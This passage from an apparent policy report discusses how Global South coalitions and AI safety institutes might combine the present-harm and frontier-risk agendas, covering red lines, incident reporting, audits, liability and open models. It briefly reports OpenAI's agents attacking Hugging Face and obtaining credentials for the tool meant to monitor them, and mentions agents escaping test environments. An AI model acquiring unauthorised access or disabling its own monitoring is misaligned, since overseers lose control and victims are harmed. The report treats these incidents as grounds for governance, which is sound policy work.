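The five coalitions that reported on the UN Dialogue in July 2026 also tried to combine the two agendas. They proposed red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that governments should prohibit or suspend. According to the report on the Global Network Initiative's website, these include biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, and targeting decisions without meaningful human control. They also include systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

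The last item is a frontier risk of the kind governments discussed at Bletchley Park, and two Southern coalitions endorsed it alongside a ban on mass surveillance. This is direct evidence that their agenda can include some frontier risk. It is less clear how much they wanted the item, because the moratorium they had demanded earlier that month covered four other systems. One of the other three coalitions may have proposed it.

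The two prohibitions would also need very different enforcement. An inspector could look for mass surveillance in police contracts and control rooms. To find out whether a model meaningfully enhances a biological threat, testers have to compare what people can do with and without it. If volunteers complete 10% of a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task without the model and 15% with it, the model has helped, but the coalitions don't say how much help counts as "meaningfully" enhancing a threat.

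The list omits loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The report does say that human oversight becomes more urgent as AI assistants act across more applications and devices, but there the coalitions are mainly concerned that someone remain accountable for decisions. They published the report on 31 July, before METR's account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They described the list as illustrative, so they could add to it.

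A red line on loss of control could be fairly specific, for example by prohibiting the release of systems that, in tests, acquire unauthorised credentials or disable their own monitoring. Ravindran and Joshi report that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them. Their article is also slight evidence that the agendas can coexist, since Ravindran helps run a network devoted mostly to present harms.

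### Tools that serve both agendas

A shared institution makes most sense where the same legal power or skill helps with both kinds of risk.

| Tool | Use against frontier risk | Use against present harms | Can the agendas share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Agents that escape a test environment | Wrongful refusals and dangerous mistranslations | Yes, with separate queues |
| Independent audits | Checking a developer's safety claims | Checking a lender's or ministry's decisions | Partly, because auditors need access to different records |
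| Liability | Damage by a company's agents | Injuries to data workers or people a system excludes | Many of the legal rules, yes |
| Tests before release | Dangerous capabilities | Failures in particular languages | Yes, if testers have the languages |
| Weapons-capability tests | Help with pathogens or explosives | Very little | No, they need specialists and secure facilities |
| Wage claims | Very little | Unpaid or underpaid data work | No, they need unions, labour inspectors and courts |

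Incident reporting is a strong candidate for covering both kinds of risk because the organisation responsible may not understand what has happened. Ravindran and Joshi say OpenAI fully understood what its agents had done only after about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure. In Hyderabad, Bismillah Bee had to trace the owner of the car that led to her family losing its ration card. An incident office should listen to outsiders, since they supplied important evidence in both cases.

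An institution covering both kinds of risk would need different ways to receive reports. A security engineer can send computer logs, but a family that has lost its rice ration needs someone to answer the phone in Urdu or Telugu. In the same month, an office might receive one serious report about escaped AI agents and 10,000 about wrongful refusals. If the same ten people handled everything in order of urgency, they might never reach the refusals. Separate queues would prevent this, and staff could still search both for faults in the same model.

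Many countries need new expertise to carry out independent audits. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) observes that methods for assessing whether AI is trustworthy were developed mainly in rich economies and leave many risks elsewhere unaddressed. An auditor who learns to check test conditions and failure rates can use those skills on both frontier models and credit-scoring systems.

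Liability rules could help with both kinds of risk without a new institute. The five coalitions want countries to cooperate on tracing harm to particular design choices and on dividing responsibility when several companies are involved. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would face both problems, as do the Nairobi moderators suing a contractor and its client.

India's debate about binding rules shows how a country might divide regulation between present harms and frontier risks. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules voluntary for models but make them binding where organisations use AI in hiring, credit, insurance or public services. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wants an independent regulator that could also delay the release of an unsafe frontier model, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). His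 proposal covers both kinds of risk, though his company would presumably gain from more testing. Mangalwedhe's could protect families in Telangana sooner, but it would leave frontier models largely to other countries until an Indian laboratory trained one.

### Open models and the fear of being cut off

Institutions cannot easily combine the two agendas where one involves spreading a technology and the other involves restricting it. Many Southern groups want open models, which anyone can download, and public compute to run them. Some people concerned about frontier risk want to restrict both.

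The case for openness became much easier to make in June 2026, after restrictions on access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, asked the United States for protection against abrupt cut-offs, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that, according to the Indian government, the United States promised continued access. A smaller country might not get such a promise. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it whatever happens between governments.

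Local researchers can also examine and adapt an open model. Segun and colleagues say that models adapted with local data are more likely to be accurate and relevant, and less likely to be biased. Openness therefore has a safety benefit as well as an economic one. For example, a Nigerian university could fix a model's Yoruba safeguards without waiting for the developer.

Anyone else can also adapt the model and remove its safeguards. A company that runs its model only on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can recall copies of an open model already downloaded. The same white paper warns that terrorist groups in Africa use open tools for propaganda and could use them to hide their identities. It cites an archive of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist groups, although the figure does not show how many came from open models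 or how much damage they did. The autumn's cyberattacks with cheap open models are stronger evidence for restricting such models.

The conflict over public compute is smaller than the one over open models. If training a frontier model takes 100,000 advanced chips 100 days, a public centre with 1,000 similar chips would need about 27 years to do the same. Governments could therefore exempt centres of that size from limits on frontier training without much risk. Removing the safeguards from an existing open model takes far less computing power, so a centre would still need to know who its users were and what they were doing.

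Ravindran and Joshi call for tiered access rules, which could offer a compromise on open models. For example, anyone might download a model for translation or crop diseases, while only approved researchers could use one that greatly helped with cyberattacks. The five coalitions also set a condition, supporting open models "where embedded in pro-commons governance", but they do not explain what that would require of a developer.

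It is difficult to decide which models to restrict. If rules cover only the most capable models at the time, a model with a dangerous capability becomes freely available once newer models overtake it. If rules cover every model above a fixed level of general capability, ordinary models will eventually exceed that level, and Southern developers could lose access to tools that everyone else relies on. Rules based on specific dangerous abilities would avoid some of these problems, because a model can be excellent at Yoruba and useless for making pathogens. They would work less well for cyberattacks, since much of the skill needed to attack a computer system is also needed to defend it.

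India has already faced that last problem. In July 2026 it was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic and other companies use a powerful model to find weaknesses in important software. Krishnan estimated that India could do 60 to 70% of its security testing with the models it already had, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). On that estimate, restricting the best models would leave 30 to 40% of the work undone. A fair restriction would therefore have to include guaranteed access for public-sector cybersecurity teams in the South, under the same security conditions as their American counterparts. Southern groups would still have reason to distrust the restriction if Washington could withdraw that guarantee.

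### Where the money goes

A joint institute could promise to cover both agendas and then neglect one. Britain's institute initially included social harms in its work, then moved towards security threats. The African Hub has a mandate for both safety and security, but has so far put much of its effort into gendered harms. These shifts in emphasis need not be dishonest, since staff tend to do work they know how to do and funders to pay for results they recognise.

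A list of projects can hide how unevenly an institute divides its money. If an institute runs ten studies of present harms at $50,000 each and ten frontier tests at $1 million each, it can truthfully say that half its projects concern present harms, although they receive less than 5% of the money. An institute can also neglect frontier risks, for example by warning about loss of control in every speech while employing nobody who can test for it.

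An institute could publish its spending, staff time and computing use for each kind of risk, along with what changed as a result. Equal budgets would not make sense, because some tests cost more than others. The institute could also give people who work on each kind of risk a vote on any large transfer of resources between the two. The Global South AI Safety Report could publish the same figures for every institute it covers, starting with the members of its own network.
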